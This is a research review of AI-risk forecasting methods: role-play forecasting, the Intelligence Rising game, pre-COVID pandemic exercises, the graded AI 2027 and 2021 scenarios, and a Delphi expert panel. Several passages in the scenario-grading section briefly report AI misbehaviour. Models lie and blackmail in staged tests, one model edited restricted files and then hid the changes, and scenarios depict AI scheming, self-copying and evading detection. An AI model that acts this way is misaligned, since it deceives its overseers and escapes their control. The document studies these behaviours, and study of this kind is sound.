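In their own workshops, held in June and July 2025, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and they liked it best for sorting notes. The risks it suggested tended to concern what the model could or couldn't do, while people more often named slow effects on society. Language models have improved so much since then that this division of labour may not last, and the weak result for kidney allocation could already be out of date.

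The chatbot teams wrote their lists in the summer of 2025, so an evaluator could now check them against later events. The AI Incident Database, the public collection of reports of harm from AI that the assistant searched, has kept growing. The evaluator could collect every incident with a companion chatbot reported since the workshops and have someone who doesn't know which team wrote which list mark the matches. Six teams are too few to settle which method is best, but the check would rely on events instead of raters' opinions, and it would show which harms all six teams missed.

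## Do role-play exercises predict behaviour, and are their warnings acted on?

Some dangers of AI depend more on what companies and governments decide than on how a system fails. For example, a developer might rush a release because a rival is close behind. Role-play is one way to forecast such decisions. In experiments on past disputes, groups who played the parties reached the real decision about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as people who only read about the dispute predicted it. Exercises have been much less successful at getting people to act on their warnings. Britain and the United States both rehearsed a pandemic in the few years before COVID-19 and found serious weaknesses, but many of these remained when the virus arrived.

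### Acting out a dispute

In role-play forecasting, participants act out a conflict, each playing one of the people involved, and the decision they reach is the forecast. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with two other ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended.

One case was a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Each read descriptions of their own role and the dispute, then started negotiating. If the two sides had not agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. The players then picked the option closest to their agreement from a fixed list. In 18 of 22 groups, their choice matched the real settlement.

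Two other groups read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely. One was 290 people using unaided judgement, and the other was 21 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, the unaided group produced 207, and the game theorists produced 99. The table shows how many forecasts were correct.

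| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists want financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel managers disagree about new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board is at odds with its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
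| Nurses and managers negotiate pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes entirely from the drug company case, in which nobody played the customers. Without that case, the averages are 28% for game theorists, 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up with eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, reports nearly the same result: 31% for game theorists, 32% for students using unaided judgement and 62% for role-play.

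Six conflicts are a small sample, however many groups acted them out. But role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, and if the two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 3% chance of either one winning every time. The size of the advantage is less certain. J. Scott Armstrong, who had already argued that role-play was more accurate, supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the work. Because the list of possible outcomes was fixed, the experiments also tested only how well people judge known possibilities, not whether role-play brings up outcomes that nobody had thought of.

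Acting out the roles seems essential. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 other students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict decisions in nine conflicts. This did not improve their accuracy, whereas groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts got 60% right. One person can probably imagine what a union will demand, but not how the talks will go after several rounds of offers and refusals. An AI company therefore probably won't gain much by asking its analysts to imagine a rival's point of view.

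### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition over AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 players form four teams: two governments, typically the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Teams choose up to two policy actions, some of them secret, and decide what AI research to do. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice. Many games end with one or more teams building an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

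The three facilitators agreed on twelve recurring patterns. Teams constantly stole each other's AI secrets. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it in their own research. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Few games produced a treaty to slow down, and usually at least one team secretly broke it. Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, which often led to a better ending. But no team that had built the most advanced kind of AI delayed deploying it over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew the risks well.

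Green's players produced the outcome themselves, but much of the outcome in Intelligence Rising comes from the facilitator and the rules, so it would be a mistake to read these patterns as forecasts. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly explains the finding that governments fall behind. Similarly, facilitators found nationalisation easier in China than in the United States, but they had made American teams pass extra checks before nationalising a company. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge pushing the game's stories in particular directions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

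The teams may have refused to delay because the game was about to end. A team that holds back on the last turn may lose, while a real company that waits two months will usually still be in business. Players also know that nobody dies if the dice go badly. But Green's players also knew they were acting, and most were students who had never negotiated a pay deal, so pretence and inexperience do not necessarily ruin a forecast. However, they had descriptions of particular people in a real dispute, whereas the players of Intelligence Rising, mostly Americans and Europeans, had to work out for themselves how China's leaders would reason. The facilitators found that, in the game, China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the gravest risks, but this may mainly reflect what Western players believe about China.

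Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare one feature of the game with later events. In 2019 the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they themselves expected, partly to make players consider the possibility, and by 2024 they thought the faster pace had been closer to the truth. That is a good reason to rehearse futures in which AI progress seems too fast. But the pace was a design choice, so its accuracy is not evidence that the players' decisions were realistic. The facilitators also mention similarities between the games and real events, such as the contest over computer chips. But people who look for similarities afterwards will usually find some, and the record forms covered what happened in each game, not what anyone expected to happen in the world.

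A better forecasting exercise could borrow Green's design and focus on one decision, such as whether a company releases a model that has failed a safety test when a rival is about to release its own. Ten separate groups would act it out, with no facilitator to decide the result, and the organiser would publish their answers before the real company chose. Green estimates that ten role-play forecasts cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description.

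### Warnings before COVID-19

An accurate forecast can be useless if nobody believes it. Green reports that executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed. A manager later said the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

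In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. It identified some of the right problems four years before COVID-19, but officials left the follow-up work unfinished and the exercise did little for preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the 12 actions that came out of it, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing or the work on quarantine. When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea quickly found and isolated its first cases. The department concluded in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems sooner if it had understood Asian countries' methods earlier.

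Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. *Annex B* (2020), Public Health England's official report, concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, local officials doubted that social care could cope with the patients hospitals planned to send there.

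The government set up a board in 2017 to deal with the findings. The board finished a draft emergency law and some of the planning for large numbers of deaths, but not the plans for expanding hospital and social care. The work was already late when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

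In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. That November, the government stated in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) that it had taken forward actions on all 22. Both statements can be true, because officials can take an action forward without finishing it. In another government document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials matched the lessons to follow-up work that included "business-as-usual" activities, a standard by which hardly any lesson could count as neglected.

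Finishing all 22 would still have left a large gap. Cygnus simulated an influenza outbreak that was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping the spread. Britain had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch in 2020.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place in August 2019 and also imagined an influenza pandemic. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services was supposed to lead the response, but its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that it had no way to direct other departments. The report also found that the department lacked the more than $10 billion it would need immediately, that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and that states were unsure how to ask for supplies.

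HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. But the exercise report's opening message is dated 9 December 2019, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that federal health officials learned of the new disease on 30 December. Three weeks was too little time to build mask factories. The committee's majority does blame the government for an initial response that did not match the severity of the crisis, and for failing to act on decades of earlier warnings about poor planning.

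One record of how often governments act on such warnings comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and tracks whether agencies carry out its recommendations. Press Herald gives the figures for GAO's advice to HHS on leading public health emergencies, and Government Executive's *Agencies have only completed about half of GAO's COVID-19 recommendations* (2024) gives those for its pandemic recommendations.

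| Recommendations | Total | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, United Kingdom, by June 2020 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Cygnus, Scotland, when COVID-19 arrived | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| GAO to HHS on public health emergencies, since 2007 | 115 | 33 | 29% |
| GAO on COVID-19, by August 2024 | 428 | 208 | 49% |

Auditors' advice differs from the lessons of an exercise, and some recommendations are much harder to carry out than others. Even so, an organisation that runs an exercise should probably expect not to finish acting on about half or more of its lessons unless it takes unusual steps to follow them up. Some of the work it does complete might have happened without the exercise.

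### Rehearsing the wrong crisis

Defenders of exercises argue that people who have practised together will respond better even if the real crisis looks different. The British minister Oliver Dowden told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic. The inquiry also heard that the planning had increased stocks of critical medicines. These benefits are plausible, since staff and medicines are useful in many emergencies. But the same planning had halted work on pandemics, and ministers had an interest in defending it. The benefits also seem to have come from hiring and buying rather than from rehearsal.

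The exercises provide some evidence of better coordination. After Cygnus, participants reported that agencies had worked well together and that those outside the health service understood a pandemic better. HHS found that it had worked closely with the federal disaster agency and that senior officials could hold their meetings online, which mattered a few months later. But these are the impressions of people who had just taken part. The same is true of Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators think players left with more humility about planning and more concern for cybersecurity. These changes could help an AI company, but only if the company then pays for better security.

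Scheduling an exercise may do some good by itself. Most of the local emergency partnerships in Cygnus revised and practised their pandemic plans in the months before it. Only 8 of the 42 partnerships took part, so an evaluator could compare how those eight coordinated in the spring of 2020 with how the other 34 did. The organisers did not choose the eight at random, and better-prepared areas may have been keener to join, so the evaluator would need to match each one with an area whose plans had been in a similar state before Cygnus.

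## How accurate have written scenarios of AI progress been?

Some forecasters write year-by-year scenarios of AI progress, with dates and figures that anyone can check later. Two well-known ones got the direction of the technology largely right. One reader found that 19 of the 35 claims a 2021 essay made about 2022 to 2024 had come true in full. A 2025 scenario described many developments that followed, but placed most of the measurable ones too early. The two scenarios' record on dangers is more uneven, and it is hard to say whether writing the forecasts as stories made them more accurate.

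### One path instead of several

Kokotajlo (2021) observed in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors know how a story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas in reality each event follows from earlier ones. He therefore wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking 2022 as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He posted the result in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

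Kokotajlo wrote only one path, the most plausible he could manage at that level of detail, whereas a scenario planner would have written several. A single path is a poor test for a decision, because a policy that suits it may fail in every other future. But if the path includes dates, people can score it against what actually happened.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to write *AI 2027*, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until AI surpasses humans in 2027, and then splits into two endings. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, but 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile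 fast scenario. On that reading, there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario, so slower progress would not by itself mean the forecast had failed.

To score a story, someone has to turn it into separate claims, and the score can depend on how they split it. One sentence in the 2021 essay gives four details about the biggest models of 2023: they have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, take a year to train, and use up a significant fraction of the chipmaker Nvidia's output. If three of those details were right, a grader who treated the sentence as one claim would give it half a point out of one for being partly correct, while a grader who split it would give it three points out of four. Other sentences have no threshold, so no measurement can settle them. For example,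 "The hype is building", from the section on 2022, became the claim "In 2022, the hype is building".

Even the number of claims in the essay is a matter of judgment. The essay's grader used a language model to extract claims and accepted 23 of the 29 it listed, including two that the grader had missed.

### The 2021 essay, year by year

The grader marked the claims in 2025, with these results.

| Year | Claims | Fully correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong | Share fully correct |
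|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Predictions about later years were less accurate, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. Nobody should have expected all 35 predictions to come true, because the probability that they all do can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one (the conjunction rule).

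The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and gave every wrong claim at least a 3. Two of the most impressive correct claims were that by 2023 revenue would repay a model's training costs within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would take about $5 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. These ratings are useful but not rigorous, because the grader already knew the outcomes when judging how hard they had been to foresee, spent about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

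Other readers would have marked some claims differently. The essay predicted that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and the grader counted this among its best predictions. Collier (2026) presented it as a miss when interviewing Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute it. The grader thought the essay was clearly wrong that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, while another reader thought that was exactly right. Changing one verdict for 2024 moves that year's share of correct claims by six percentage points.

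In the interview, Kokotajlo was pleased with the sequence he had laid out: programs that predict text, chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and then groups of agents that check each other's work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He also felt good about having useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. He had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. His story has hundreds of millions talking to them regularly by 2026, but he said the number was already in the billions.

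He had been too optimistic about how quickly companies would build chip factories. He had also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, but they trained them on problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead. He said he should have done more "napkin math" on the business case, since video games are expensive for a model to process and would bring in little revenue. He had predicted that American restrictions on selling chips to China would come in 2024, two years later than they did.

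### AI 2027 against the calendar

In February 2026 AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the later scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025 in detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The scenario has the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.

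Overall, the AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. When it counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. To see the effect, suppose the seven computing predictions ran at 90% of the expected pace, and four other categories had two predictions each, all at 55%. (These numbers are invented.)

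$$\text{by prediction: } \frac{7 \times 90 + 8 \times 55}{15} \approx 71\% \qquad \text{by category: } \frac{90 + 4 \times 55}{5} = 62\%$$

The organisation preferred the average by category because it was mainly unsure how capable a model would become with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power would be available. That reason seems sound, and the organisation chose the less flattering figure.

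The choice of baseline matters just as much. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time was growing at 104% of the expected pace relative to a central run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 66% relative to the graph that readers saw, which contained an error.

Outside graders were sometimes more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario, and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. However, the predicted 85% score on SWE-bench Verified had not been reached even by the end of the year, when the best result was 80.9%.

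In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% of the predicted pace. Some of that rise may come from a change in the list of predictions. The AI Futures Project had dropped its old benchmark predictions, including the one on software problems that was badly wrong, but also computing predictions that were mostly on schedule, so the net effect is unclear. Its biggest remaining error was about public attention. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase in Americans' concern about AI, though the forecasters thought the subject had become much more prominent.

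Two assessments from November 2026 reach opposite conclusions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had used their own model to estimate a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up.

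Eleven days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with figures on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. The scenario's curve for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was more than 100 times too high. By Naam's figures, such a task at OpenAI would take a person only about 12 minutes.

Naam's finding and METR's estimate could both be true. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic alone and is partly a judgement, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The curve in the scenario also came from test problems with clear right answers, which are easier for AI than messy office work. And agents that are reliable only on short tasks might still speed up a company a great deal, if its staff can assign thousands of those tasks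 and check the results. AI 2027 probably overestimated what an agent can do alone, and perhaps underestimated how much agents would help the people building them.

### Which dangers came early?

An independent tracker of AI 2027 listed 53 predictions in April 2026: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Those confirmed, ahead or on track made up 51% of the total, or 87% if the emerging and not yet testable predictions are excluded. The tracker's operator, who used AI agents to gather the evidence, noticed that most predictions about capabilities were late while several about security and government were early, and concluded that the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them.

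The individual dangers only partly fit that description. In this table, the prediction about propaganda comes from the 2021 essay and the rest come from AI 2027.

| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to code is also a good hacker | Late 2025 | Clearly true by April 2026 |
| A model could break into servers, copy itself and hide | January 2027 | Not shown by April 2026 |
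| A model could substantially help make bioweapons | Late 2025 | On time, by developers' own ratings |
| Models lie in staged tests | Late 2025 | On time |
| Shocking behaviour in ordinary use stops | Late 2025 | Doubtful |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | By mid-2026 | Not achieved by August 2026 |
| China merges its leading AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
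| AI propaganda grows until rival groups use separate internets | 2024 to 2026 | Much less than predicted |

Hacking is the strongest example of an ability arriving earlier than the scenario predicted. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws on its own, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker counts this as about a year early, comparing Mythos with a model in the scenario's section on early 2027. But January 2027 was only nine months away, and the scenario's model for that month could also survive and spread by itself. The *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a group of forecasters who had worked on the scenario's timelines and found its story far-fetched, says that Mythos had not reached that level.

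Whether misaligned behaviour appeared earlier than predicted depends on which passage of the scenario is compared with events. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026) puts scheming and self-preservation more than 18 months ahead of schedule, because models had already resorted to blackmail in tests, while the scenario's scheming model appears in September 2027. But those tests were staged, and the scenario has models lying in "a few rigged demos" in late 2025. Compared with that passage, the blackmail came roughly on time. Better evidence of early misalignment is an incident FutureSearch describes, in which Mythos found a way to edit restricted files and then hid the changes without being told to.

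The scenario was too hopeful about ordinary use. It predicted no further unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, but isn't sure how far users had provoked it.

The clearest miss was in predictions about AI propaganda. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got it wrong, but added that people who run fake accounts don't publish their results, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had feared. The blog Second Thoughts also quotes an AI 2027 author conceding that AI propaganda had been less effective than people feared.

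The predicted dangers that appeared on time or early are mostly things a generally capable model can do. Hacking is itself a capability, so saying that the risks came before the capabilities is misleading. The predictions that failed mostly depended on a decision by a government, party or company, such as to merge its laboratories or pay for better security.

The apparent exception, conflict between AI companies and the American government, is only a loose match. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their posts in May 2027. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to cross certain lines, but a government blacklisting a company is rather different from a laboratory sidelining some of its staff, and a judge blocked the designation. Anyone who compares a long story with the news will find many matches like this.

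### Forecasts without a story

AI Digest, a website, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, one question at a time. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
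| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd's forecasts, like AI 2027's, were too high on software problems and public concern. The crowd underestimated hacking, and it gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which OpenAI did. It gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to one for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median forecasts on these three questions have an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are very few, and the outcomes are a company's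 ratings of its own models, not harms.

AI 2027 predicted revenue much better than the crowd did. Its figure for OpenAI was within about 10% of the actual one, while the crowd's forecast for the three companies combined was about half the actual total. The comparison is unfair to the crowd, because AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure and the fastest growth that respondents commonly assumed, the crowd would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

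The groups also overlapped. Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, co-founded AI Digest, and half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The survey therefore compares two ways of forecasting among people with fairly similar views. This helps isolate the effect of a story, but it gives little evidence of how sceptics would have done.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has ended each edition since 2018 with a short list of predictions for the following year, which its team later grades. The team counts 33 of the 69 predictions as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That makes 48% fully correct, compared with 54% for the 2021 essay, but the essay contains only 35 claims, so a gap this small could easily be chance.

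The predictions also differed in difficulty. The essay's graded claims covered about three years and the State of AI Report's predictions cover only one, which should have made the essay less accurate. But the report's team deliberately chose unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within twelve months, and none of their predictions is as safe as the essay's claim that "the hype is building". Graders could adjust for this by asking someone who doesn't know the outcomes to estimate how likely each claim looked when it was written.

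The mistakes are similar across methods. In an analysis that gave half credit for partial hits, the report team's predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% on geopolitics. Kokotajlo's misses on chip factories and China's role fit the same pattern. Many of the team's missed predictions had the right direction but were too early. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

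### Fame, marking and the rising tide

People remember the 2021 essay because it did well. Astral Codex Ten says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the years since. If 20 people had each written a story with 35 claims, and each claim had an even chance of coming true, the average writer would get 17 or 18 right, but the best would get about 23 right by luck alone. Claims in the same story also tend to succeed or fail together, because many depend on the overall pace of progress, and this would raise the best score further.

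That calculation doesn't show that Kokotajlo was lucky, because in 2021 many of his claims seemed well under 50% likely. But the essay came out of a workshop on writing such stories, and any others the participants wrote would be a natural comparison. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later criticised his misses to produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021 and that had turned out more accurate. There is less reason to suspect luck with AI 2027, because people were already tracking it before they knew how it would turn out.

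Self-grading, a more obvious worry, doesn't seem to have produced lenient grades so far. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario more harshly than the outside check had the previous autumn. Its grade for how much AI speeds up software research may even have been too harsh. After publication, a trial by METR led the forecasters to lower their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, so even after real growth during 2025, the estimate only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start. The AI Futures Project says that this "arguably" makes the grade unfair. The bigger problem is that nobody measures the speed-up well, which gives any grader a lot of freedom.

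Graders also prefer claims they can check. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a partly AI-written scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, finds three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It acknowledges that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so this and similar scorecards favour figures over strategic claims that may matter more. Graders have therefore often assessed AI 2027's revenue forecasts, but rarely its account of how a company would respond to evidence that its model was deceiving it.

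Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. A writer could therefore have earned a good record in these years by expecting rapid progress, whether or not they wrote a scenario. Forecasters' opinions also change more than a published scenario suggests. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers slipped to late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Because the scenario's text is fixed, readers can at least see which of these revisions moved towards the original story.

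Kokotajlo argues for writing stories mostly because it helps the writer notice things. He told Collier that writing out each step can expose a plot hole, or show that something he had dismissed makes sense. He said he thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings and place in the world only when he reached that part of the 2021 essay. His claim is about what a scenario covers, which none of these gradings measures. The essay still had a gap in its account of how chatbots describe themselves. Kokotajlo said he had not foreseen that their strange behaviour would reinforce itself as people posted conversations with them online and the posts entered the data used to train later models.

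## What have expert panels on AI risk found, and can their answers be checked?

A written scenario gives the views of a few authors, but a panel can collect those of hundreds of specialists. In late 2025, a Delphi panel of 272 people judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Nobody can check those figures before 2030, and no event could ever confirm some of the panel's other answers. But similar groups have made forecasts about AI progress that can already be checked. Most of them underestimated that progress, and because they erred in the same direction, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

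### Twenty-four risks, five levels of harm

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited people who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had published at least three substantial pieces on it. They invited 826 people from their own lists and from participants' suggestions, and 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The panel had members in 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a leading AI company. The organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

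The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democracy. These are the thresholds for two of those areas.

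| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The panellists did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

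| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
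| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Under 10% |

The order means little, since only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. When all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Random picks would give each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

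The panel agreed more about who would be harmed and who should act. It rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Some of that difference comes from the rule, because a median at the top of a five-point scale requires at least half the panel to have chosen that answer, while a median in the middle is possible even if few people chose it.

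Saeri and colleagues don't report how far answers moved between rounds, though someone could work it out from the raw data they published. This matters because in earlier Delphi experiments answers often converged more than they improved. The online form also filled in each person's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged, and the feedback on severity included an AI-written summary of the panel's comments. A reader therefore can't tell whether 21.5% is what the specialists thought at the start or what they arrived at after two rounds of feedback.

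### What an evaluator could check in 2030

The forecasts of catastrophe would be difficult to score, even though they have a deadline. The scale puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. A very expensive cyberattack is much easier to imagine than one that kills a million people, so some of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks may reflect financial losses rather than deaths. Two panellists who both wrote 20% might have had different events in mind. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because the organisers raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a trial run and left a gap below it. The scale has no column for harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks, so Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their charts.

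Someone would also have to decide which harms AI had caused. One panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that those patients miss out on transplants and die waiting. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, it is unclear how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula. The panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI, and events up to 2030 will not settle that question.

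Even with agreed rules, an evaluator could score at most one of the two scenarios, since the world will not follow both.

Still, the figures do imply something checkable. The expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the events are connected. Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance and the other six at least 5%, so the panel's averages imply

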